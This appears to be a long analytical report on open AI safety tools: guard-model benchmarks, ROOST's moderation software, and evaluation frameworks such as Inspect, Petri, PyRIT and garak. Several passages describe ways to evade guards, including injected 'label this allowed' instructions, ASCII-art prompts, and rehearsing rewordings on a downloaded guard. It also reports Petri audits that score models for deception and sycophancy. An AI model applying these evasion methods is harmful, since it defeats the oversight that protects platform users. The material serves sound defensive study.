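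A guard with fixed categories would probably have let the post through, because few such guards have a category for cheating at games. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested one such guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on DynaBench, a set of conversations with rules written by users. Qwen3Guard caught about 2% of the violations. But as *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, many DynaBench rules are instructions such as "Never use emojis". Alibaba did not build Qwen3Guard to enforce those.

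Guards that follow a written policy have their own problems. OpenAI warns that the guard's reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy, so a moderator should not treat it as a reliable explanation of the guard's decision. The text being classified may also come from an attacker and contain instructions such as "label this post as allowed". In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to talk the model into granting access against its operator's instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 51%, while the general model it was made from scored 64%. OpenAI considers such tests less important for a guard because users don't chat with it directly. That seems to understate the risk, since users write much of the text a guard has to classify.

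### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three classification tests. In the first, the model applies several policies to each text at once and scores only if it gets every one right. The other two use ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot, and a moderation data set that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on its internal tool, Safety Reasoner.

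| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no guard training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no guard training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

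The scores in the first column look worse than they are, because a model has to apply every policy correctly to score. One that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. This column also has the widest gap between OpenAI's public and internal models, with the internal Safety Reasoner six points ahead of the larger public model. On the public data sets, Safety Reasoner leads by two points on ToxicChat and trails by a tenth of a point on the 2022 set, so a developer who looked only at public benchmarks would think the free version was about as good.

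OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, but with general exam questions, which do not measure how well a guard classifies messages.

gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so outside testers have to write their own. *AprielGuard* (2025) supplied one in order to include the model in its comparison. The model's score in such tests therefore depends partly on how well the testers write the policy.

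### What outside tests found

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of the three works for a company that sells guards. These are some of their results for 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless prompts:

| Guard | Maker | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Alibaba | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
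| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | IBM | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Nvidia | 87.6% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

Qwen3Guard leads partly because it ran in strict mode, which counts messages it labels "controversial" as harmful. Without strict mode, it would have caught 82.3%. ShieldGemma 2B is a small version of Google's guard, so its score is weak evidence of how the larger versions perform. OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b, with a short instruction and no guard training, caught 93.5%, but took almost four times as long as Qwen3Guard.

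#### Disguised and unfamiliar attacks

Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of that test. They also ran general models and dedicated attack detectors on disguised prompts. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, the most sensitive, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Prompts drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters evaded almost every system, with a median detection rate of 11.6%.

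*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B again came first overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points. However, Granite Guardian and Nvidia's guard sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

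Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as business or research. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Anyone who chose a guard by its public benchmark results would have picked one that missed most of these new attacks.

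#### Long policies and other languages

Zhang and colleagues asked models to list exactly which rules of a written policy a conversation had broken. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, 2.0% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 0.2% when the policy also used unfamiliar concepts. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% in the same three settings.

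When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, the guard's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Splitting up a policy is therefore worthwhile, but the policies with exceptions had about 29 rules each, so checking one conversation takes about 29 calls to the guard. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) similarly split up the social network Bluesky's policy, asking Mistral's guard, Shieldstral, about ten kinds of harm separately for each post.

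Most of the figures for languages other than English come from the guards' makers. Lenin and colleagues report an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages for a multilingual HaloGuard, compared with 78.1 for the best version of Qwen3Guard. They trained HaloGuard on data from the same project that produced the test, which probably raised its score. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), about a newer Nvidia guard, also reports results for each language, since a good average can hide a language in which the guard barely works.

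### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate guard model raises mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful and the guard catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages, so 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or 8.7%, are correct.

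In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, d the share of those that the guard catches and f the share of harmless messages it flags, the share of correct alerts is p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f). When p is small, f matters much more than d. Raising d from 95% to 100% in the example would increase the share of correct alerts only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Lowering f makes a far bigger difference:

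| Harmless messages flagged | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

Published tests rarely measure false alarms this finely. A guard that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages would have a 22% chance of flagging none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O. Two guards with perfect scores on those prompts could therefore need very different numbers of human reviewers.

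In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe Iris, an English-only guard model released by their company, Reflection. Iris scores each message from 0 to 1 in 14 fixed categories, and users choose how high a score triggers an alert. When each model was allowed to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful ones and the next best model caught 66.1%. Guards that reason tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes them miss many real violations. Reflection ran this comparison on its own benchmark, with its own policy, so outside tests may well show a smaller lead.

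Using two guards in a row can also reduce false alarms. In some areas, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. In the example, a second guard would check only 1,094 of the 100,000 messages. If it caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 86 real cases and 10 false alarms would remain, so roughly 90% of alerts would be correct. This assumes the two guards' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because the same harmless message can easily confuse both. Checking can also use a lot of computing power, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total.

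#### The work left to each user

Ovalle and colleagues tell users to treat Iris's default threshold as a starting point and choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations. Such a sample takes a lot of work when harm is rare. To find 100 harmful messages at a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone has to read about 100,000. At ten seconds each, that is 278 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. Reading only the messages that a sensitive guard flags is much quicker, but the sample then leaves out every harmful message the guard misses.

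The accuracy of a guard that takes instructions also depends on how they are worded. Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of prompts correctly with a very short instruction and 86.1% with a longer one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longer instruction raised accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%. A developer who switches models may have to rewrite the instruction and test it again.

Nobody gives away the work of adapting a guard model to a particular service, and it would be hard to share. A poison-control service and a children's homework app should treat a question about overdoses differently, so they need different labels for the same message. Both would also have trouble publishing their users' conversations. Free guard models therefore help a company with a safety team much more than one whose only programmer keeps the default settings.

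### What the companies keep

OpenAI has made some of this work easier by publishing policies. In March 2026 it released a set for protecting teenagers, covering six kinds of risk, such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Common Sense Media, a children's media group that helped with the policies, said developers often had to start from scratch. The policies come with test sets for measuring the effect of a change. But OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) states that the published policies do not show the full extent of the company's internal policies or safeguards.

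Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a detailed policy exactly what they can get away with. But the secrecy also means outsiders have to rediscover difficult cases that OpenAI's staff have already worked through.

Most companies also keep their training data private. *TRACE* lists only "in-house data" for Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. Large AI companies see attacks in the daily traffic of their products, and small developers have no comparable source.

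Anthropic has published the method behind its main guards, the Constitutional Classifiers, but not the trained models, so Waibl and colleagues could not include them in their comparison. One of the classifiers scores an answer token by token and can stop it partway. The classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard 2.0 on the same idea, with their own list of 46 policies, and released the result.

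#### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to train the classifier. In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives its overall accuracy as 96% and says the classifier already runs on Claude's traffic.

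The test was small, with 300 artificial prompts according to CDO Magazine (2025). If all these figures describe the same test, at most about 100 of the prompts were harmless, because otherwise the overall accuracy would have been higher. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have about a 13% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 of them. Real attempts to build a nuclear weapon presumably occur in far fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would mean that almost every alert was wrong.

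Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members already exchange jailbreaks, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* refers readers to a fuller public account of the work, but the classifier and the NNSA's list do not appear to be public. The forum has since set up a group on nuclear risks, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists a shared understanding of tests and safeguards among the group's aims. Neither Anthropic nor the forum seems to have announced that another developer has adopted the approach.

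Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the classifier security theatre. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* summarises her argument that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That is a serious objection to claims that the classifier prevents nuclear proliferation. The classifier could still help Anthropic notice someone trying to build a weapon.

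### Practising on a downloaded guard

Attackers can test prompts against a downloaded guard as often as they like without anyone noticing. On a live service, the operator might suspend an account after 20 blocked messages. If each rewording of a harmful request had a 1% chance of getting past the guard, independently of the others, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts about 18% of the time. With a private copy, the attacker could try 500 rewordings and have a 99% chance that at least one works. They could then send only a successful one to the live service.

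An attacker who fools a downloaded copy of the guard still has to get the main model to answer, and the answer has to pass the guard that checks outputs. The downloaded copy may also behave differently from the live guard, because the operator can keep its policy and alert threshold secret even when the model is public. These secret settings protect less than a secret encryption key does, because a disguise that hides a message's meaning can work under any policy. Keeping the guard private does not stop determined attackers either, since they can keep testing it through new accounts.

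The main benefit of openness is that outsiders can find faults. Young discovered how badly Qwen3Guard did on new prompts because anyone can run it, and the same access allowed Zhang and colleagues to show how exceptions in a policy cause errors in gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic keeps its safeguards private but lets American and British government specialists test them, as its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes. Experts can then examine the safeguards without attackers getting a copy, but other companies cannot use them or compare them with their own.

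The case for publishing a guard model is stronger for everyday moderation than for a nuclear classifier. Most people who send abusive or dangerous messages will not spend a night testing 500 versions of a message against the guard, and many small developers would otherwise have no guard at all. Few developers need a nuclear classifier, and the people it is meant to stop are the most likely to practise evading it.

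### Licences, updates and abandoned guards

OpenAI, Mistral and Reflection released their guards under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products, though OpenAI adds a usage policy. Users can therefore keep running these guards even if the makers stop supporting them, which isn't possible with Lakera Guard's free tier or OpenAI's free moderation service because those run on the companies' own servers.

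Companies update open-weight guard models irregularly. *TRACE* dates one version of Llama Guard to 2023, two to 2024 and one to 2025. Meta launched Llama Guard 4 alongside LlamaFirewall, a tool for coordinating several guards, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*. Lenin and colleagues were still using version 4 in their comparison in November 2026. OpenAI called its two gpt-oss-safeguard models a research preview in October 2025, and Ovalle and colleagues tested the same two models 13 months later. The larger model's page showed 5,595 downloads in a month in mid-2026, though that count misses copies people run from elsewhere.

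Nvidia released new guard models in 2025 and 2026, and Mistral entered the field in August 2026 with Shieldstral, which accepts written policies and handles images as well as text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). Astroware attacks its own guards every week to find weaknesses.

A long gap between versions matters more for a guard than for ordinary software, though it doesn't prove that the company has abandoned the guard. If the maker disappears, users can fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line of code, but to fix a guard they have to retrain it, which requires examples. Nvidia trained its 2025 guard on a named data set of 514,617 examples, so anyone who wants to maintain it has a better start than they would with Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard or Qwen3Guard.

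## ROOST: a nonprofit that maintains safety tools for online platforms

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that maintains software online platforms use against spam, fraud and abuse. It looks after published tools when the companies that released them lose interest. It takes code that companies wrote for their own use, rebuilds it so that others can run it, and gives it away. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, grew out of a project at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

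### A field without shared parts

"Trust and safety" is the industry's name for keeping harmful content and behaviour off a platform. In RedMonk's *Anne Bertucio de Hollembeak on Why Open Source Needs Trust & Safety* (2026), ROOST's chief operating officer says the work ranges from removing child abuse material to keeping car mechanics out of a knitting forum. Bertucio de Hollembeak, who previously ran Google's open-source office, was surprised to find that the field had no free building blocks like those programmers use for databases or networks. Most of its tools were expensive and proprietary. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, says safety teams build the same things from scratch at every company and start again when they change jobs.

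Renting tools also has risks. In *Launching ROOST*, ROOST's president, Camille François, says that losing access to Smyte, an outside safety service, convinced the chat platform Discord of the need for an open system.

Discord founded ROOST together with Google, OpenAI, the games platform Roblox and five philanthropic backers, including the Knight Foundation and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) put their initial support at more than $27 million, and François put it at $28 million. After 100 days, ROOST reported a total of $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions", so some of it came as things like staff time or code. ROOST did not say how much was cash or how much each founder gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether one donor dominates.

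### Osprey: rules that act on events

Osprey checks everything that happens on a platform, such as a login or a new post, against a list of rules. Suppose a spammer opens an account on the social network Bluesky and posts a link to a T-shirt shop. If Osprey finds that the account is new, its country is on a high-risk list and the link leads to a known spam site, it labels the account a spammer, and Bluesky's moderation system acts on the label. Bluesky's real rule against T-shirt spam is about 20 lines long, according to Chang in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, a case study that ROOST published.

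Bluesky's analysts used to need an engineer for every new rule, because the rules were part of the program's code. They now write their own, and their output has risen from 13 rules a month to 22. Each day on Bluesky, Osprey handles 45 million events and triggers more than 100,000 enforcement actions. Bluesky also expects to cut its data storage costs by about $70,000 a year, or roughly 70%. The case study doesn't include the number of mistaken enforcement actions, but an error rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 a day.

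Discord wrote Osprey and donated it. Its engineers needed months to separate the code from Discord's internal systems, according to Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*. The first open version came out in October 2025, and contributors from several organisations then turned it into the more stable version 1.0, as ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* describes. Discord has since put the improved version into its own product.

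Publishing Osprey does little to help spammers, because they can read the program but not the rules each platform writes for it. New platforms don't get those rules either, so they still have to identify spam themselves, and Osprey saves them less work than a shared list of threats would. It resembles the YARA pattern-matching tool without the malware rules.

### Coop: queues for human reviewers

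Coop handles the cases that need human judgement. A platform sends it a flagged post, with details about the author and the scores from any classifiers the platform uses. Coop's rules either trigger an action at once or put the post in a queue, such as one for child safety specialists. A reviewer then chooses an action, such as deletion, and the platform carries it out. Reviewers may spend all day looking at disturbing material, so Coop can blur pictures, show them in greyscale and mute videos.

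Coop began as Cove, a paid service from a start-up. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 with philanthropic money and free legal work from the firm Perkins Coie, but its announcement did not give the price (ROOST, 2025). ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) says that "acquiring the code was the easy part". Cove had served many customers from its maker's servers and depended on particular commercial cloud services. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* explains that the staff spent months replacing those services with parts that anyone can run and turning sparse internal notes into guides for outside users. ROOST released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

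Kyodo, a messaging app with a small team, runs Coop for $260 a month, all of which goes to infrastructure such as rented servers. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), that is 60% less than the roughly $650 that alternatives would cost. Kyodo's six reviewers handled about 5,600 cases in one week. At a minute per case, that is 93 hours of work, so the reviewers' time is probably worth far more than the saving on software.

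Coop also sends reports directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States. Kyodo filed 19 reports through Coop in under two weeks. ROOST claims that these cases would otherwise have gone undetected, but Kyodo had previously filed such reports by hand, so it must have been catching some cases already. Coop's instructions were incomplete when Kyodo installed it, and volunteers helped resolve the errors.

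In June, ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reported that an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users expected to cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. By November, ROOST was describing this as a 95% cut in the safety team's costs. Such costs would normally include salaries, so the June wording is easier to believe.

### Hash lists: shared, but only with vetted users

Coop can also compare uploads with lists of known child abuse images. Platforms were sharing such lists long before ROOST existed. Discord traces this cooperation to 2009, when companies made image-matching systems available for free. The best known is Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

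PhotoDNA turns a picture into a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of how the picture looks. Unlike the file hashes in malware lists, a perceptual hash hardly changes when someone shrinks the picture or saves it in another format. The platform compares each upload's hash with the list and treats a close match as the same picture. If hashes were 100 digits long, for example, the platform might accept any pair that differed in five digits or fewer. A looser limit would catch more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures.

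NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) are among the organizations that keep such lists. Platforms must apply for access and receive only the hashes, not the images. This restricted access makes the lists club goods. Vetting is justified because someone with both the list and the matching software could keep altering an image until it no longer matched. An open-source project can't easily compile its own list, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

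Vetting also hinders honest small platforms. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) cites scarce documentation and "opaque processes to get access". The IWF now offers small businesses their own matching tool, *Image Intercept*. Coop works with a free matching program from Meta, but platforms still need credentials from NCMEC to use NCMEC's hashes.

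A hash list cannot recognise a new image, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that is free to organisations it approves. Applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST calls Coop the only free tool that does both, so a small platform can use Coop, which is open, to qualify for OpenAI's closed classifier.

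Finding out how well these classifiers work is harder for a platform. The law restricts who may handle test images, and no company wanted to be the first to publish its classifier's weaknesses. OpenAI was the first, reporting that its new classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups. The same month, ROOST began an independent study of how accurate detection tools are, led by the child-safety researcher Rebecca Portnoff.

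### Who decides what ROOST builds

ROOST (2025) announced its first board on 22 December 2025, ten months after its launch. By mid-2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed ten board members. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation co-chaired the board. Other members included the president of Mozilla, Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, and someone who worked on child safety at Google. Three more people joined later in the year, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, according to ROOST's blog.

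Employees of two donor companies sat on the board but could not outvote its other eight members. Donors were better represented on the Technical Design Committee, which guides the tools' development. Roblox, Discord and OpenAI each had one of its eight seats, and the Roblox engineer was a co-chair. ROOST believes that the people who use its tools should govern them, and Discord does use them. But none of the eight committee members was listed as working for a small platform like Kyodo, even though the project exists mainly for small platforms.

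Smaller users can also attend the public meeting that Osprey's contributors and users hold every two weeks, and anyone can comment on the roadmap. ROOST says there that priorities may change with feedback and with the contributors available, which favours organisations that can spare an engineer. ROOST builds only for organisations that host content, and the roadmap rules out tools for the people who use a platform, such as a form for reporting abuse.

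The ROOST Model Community mainly collects open safety models that companies have trained, although *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) introduced it as a place to create and refine them. It has gpt-oss-safeguard and models from Mistral, Roblox and the start-ups Zentropi and Musubi. Users can compare the models and report faults in one place, but the community cannot easily update a model if its maker keeps the training data private.

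*Roost Must Prove Itself Good. That's a Reasonable Request*, a blog post about ROOST's launch, describes an immediate split between people who welcomed better automated moderation and people who objected to the project. It criticises many of ROOST's defenders for treating the objectors as ignorant of how moderation works. ROOST has since shipped two working tools, but it is less clear how much safer they have made anyone, since most of the evidence comes from ROOST and its partners. Discord, for example, says that more than 360 million people are on platforms that use open safety tools, but that figure measures the platforms' size, not the harm prevented.

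### Whether the upkeep will last

Google and Roblox can build their own safety systems, so they are paying for tools that other companies need more. Smith, writing for Discord, says this is in large companies' own interest because abuse that becomes established on poorly protected small platforms later spreads to large ones. Safety is therefore partly a weakest-link problem, in which a large company gains by making defence cheaper for small ones.

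Osprey's future is safer than Coop's because Discord depends on Osprey every day and would have to fix it even if ROOST closed. No founding donor has announced a similar dependence on Coop. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, has used Coop since it was called Cove, but was not one of the founders. Musubi sells a hosted version of Coop, so it has a commercial reason to keep the code working. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, reviews or bug reports. On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of open technology for governments and charities. The alliance's standard covers matters such as licensing and privacy, and a listing does not guarantee money for maintenance.

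ROOST has nine founding partners, so it depends less on any one funder than the Shadowserver Foundation did when Cisco paid for almost everything. But all nine gave their start-up money at about the same time and could stop at about the same time. As of late 2026, ROOST does not appear to have announced a second round of funding or published a budget. Its website listed five staff in the middle of the year and at least seven by November.

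ROOST's *Staff Software Engineer*, an advertisement for the first such post, offered between $210,000 and $270,000 a year. If ROOST grew to 12 people who cost an average of $300,000 each, including taxes and benefits, it would spend $3.6 million a year on staff. The $28.5 million would cover that for almost eight years if it was all cash, or about four years if half of it was code and staff time. Neither estimate includes the price of Cove. Users could help pay for staff. Four organisations that each paid ROOST $70,000, the amount Bluesky expects to save on storage, would fund roughly one engineer.

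## Open software for testing AI models: Inspect, Petri and company toolkits

AI developers, governments and outside researchers need software for testing AI models, and several kinds of organisation give it away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, makes Inspect, a general framework for running tests. Anthropic made Petri, in which one AI model probes another. PyRIT, from a security team at Microsoft, and garak, from one at Nvidia, automate attacks on a model so that its owner can find weaknesses before attackers do. Users can run all four tools on their own computers and change the code.

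### One evaluation from start to finish

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes a harmless example, the Sally-Anne test, which measures whether someone can tell that another person holds a false belief.

The data set is a table of short stories, each with a question and the correct answer. In one story, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the answer is the pantry. If the question were about Noah, who did not see the move, the answer would be the bucket.

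A task combines the data set with instructions for running and marking the test. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
@task
def find_the_sweater():
    return Task(
        dataset=stories,
        solver=[chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact()
    )
```

Solvers are the steps that lead to an answer. Here `chain_of_thought` prompts the model to reason step by step, `generate` sends it the question and collects its answer, and `self_critique` has it check and improve that answer. The scorer then compares the final answer with the correct one. A simple text comparison might reject a correct answer such as "she'd check where she keeps the tins", so this task uses a language model to grade the answer.

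Inspect saves the questions, answers and marks in a log. If a model does badly, a researcher can read the log to find out whether the model misunderstood the story or the marker misjudged a correct answer. To test another company's model, the researcher changes the model's name in the command and runs the same task again.

### What a shared format saves

Suppose researchers want to run 200 tests on ten models, each from a different company and each accepting requests in a slightly different way. Connecting every test to every model separately would take 2,000 pieces of code. With a common framework, the researchers would need one piece for each test and one for each model, or 210 in total.

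Inspect Evals, a companion collection, had more than 200 ready-made tests by June 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because some of Inspect's features would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it.

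Shared logs also make comparisons more precise. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A answers 70% of 400 questions correctly and model B 65%. If a researcher knows only these averages, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the models could be equally good.

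Now suppose the logs show that A alone answered 40 questions correctly, B alone answered another 20, and the models did equally well on the rest. The standard error of A's lead is the standard deviation of the per-question differences, 0.384, divided by √400, or 1.9 points. The interval narrows to between 1.2 and 8.8 points, so A is probably better. This calculation is impossible if the two laboratories publish only their averages.

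Even with shared code, reproducing an old result is hard. When Abbas and colleagues add a published test to the collection, they run leading models on it and look for scores within 5% of the original. Larger differences are fairly common because researchers often don't report details such as the model's exact settings. To save money, contributors often check only 10–20% of the questions or stop at $100, which can leave too few questions for a reliable comparison. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so chance can easily produce a difference of more than five points.

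### The state as a producer

AISI uses Inspect for its own tests and published it in May 2024. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists outside improvements and influence over standards as benefits, and companies get much the same benefits from publishing their tools. More than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and more than 240 by June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten new versions in the first 26 days of September 2026. AISI has no AI model to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to write tests that favour one.

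The collection of tests has had much shakier support than the framework. AISI paid Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, to maintain the collection, Inspect Evals. For September to November 2025, Arcadia asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got £53,000, enough for 1.2. In *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for another $50,000, Arcadia estimated that the project would have at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer contributors promptly. Users already distrusted some of the tests and rechecked them, duplicating work that a shared collection should save.

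Those users included CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, so the US government was relying on a collection that the UK government paid to maintain. Individual grantmakers eventually supplied the $50,000, including $10,000 from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. He wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

### Petri: one model questions another

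Petri generates a new conversation on each run instead of reusing the same scenarios, as Inspect does. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction", such as "find out whether the model flatters a user who has written a bad poem". An auditor model turns this into a conversation, in which it might play a proud poet, share a poem and ask whether to give up a job to write full-time. It can also simulate tools and their results, or return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise).

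For Petri's launch in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. On overall "misaligned behaviour", where lower scores are better, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both scored about 0.15, with Claude very slightly lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others scored between 0.42 and 0.44. The worst score for deceiving users was about 0.07.

Anthropic called the results "very provisional". The scenarios were too few to cover many unusual cases, and the auditor's abilities limited what it could find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether someone was testing it, which makes its narrow lead hard to interpret.

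In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seed instructions. Each model was tested on every instruction twice, once with an auditor model from Anthropic and once with one from OpenAI. Judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored all 362 transcripts for every tested model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Using judges from several companies reduces the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own company's models, although both leading models came from companies that supplied an auditor and a judge.

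The auditor's freedom also makes repeated tests hard to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents different files, user replies and sometimes tools for the target in each run. If a model behaves worse the second time, the cause may be a detail that was missing from the first run.

### PyRIT and garak: automated attacks

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of scripts that Microsoft's security staff wrote to attack the company's own AI systems. A user gives it some harmful prompts, and a language model writes more. PyRIT sends them to the target, scores the replies and uses the scores to choose its next prompt. Microsoft (2024) released the tool in February 2024 and reported that, in a test of one of its Copilot assistants, staff generated and scored several thousand prompts in hours instead of weeks. It also warned that people still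 need to look for problems the software would miss.

Nvidia's garak is closer to a traditional vulnerability scanner. Each "probe" sends prompts that try to cause one kind of failure, and a "detector" checks the replies for that failure. For a restaurant's chatbot, a probe might ask for the secret soup recipe in 50 ways, and a detector would search the replies for the soup's ingredients. By default garak runs all its active probes, so a small company can start without a security specialist. According to Nvidia's *garak*, many companies have built products on the tool.

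Both companies probably gain from helping their customers test AI. Microsoft sells access to models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and a business that can check its chatbot is more likely to launch it. Attackers can use the tools too. The starter prompts in Microsoft's first release used well-known public jailbreaks, so they gave attackers little new information, but the automation could save attackers as much time as it saves defenders.

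### Who maintains the tools in late 2026

The contributor figures for PyRIT and the first figure for garak come from AppSec Santa, a directory of security software. The later garak figure comes from Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*.

| Tool | Original producer | Contributors | Maintainer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI | over 50 (November 2024), over 240 (June 2026) | AISI |
| Inspect Evals | AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute | no recent count | Generality Labs, a nonprofit |
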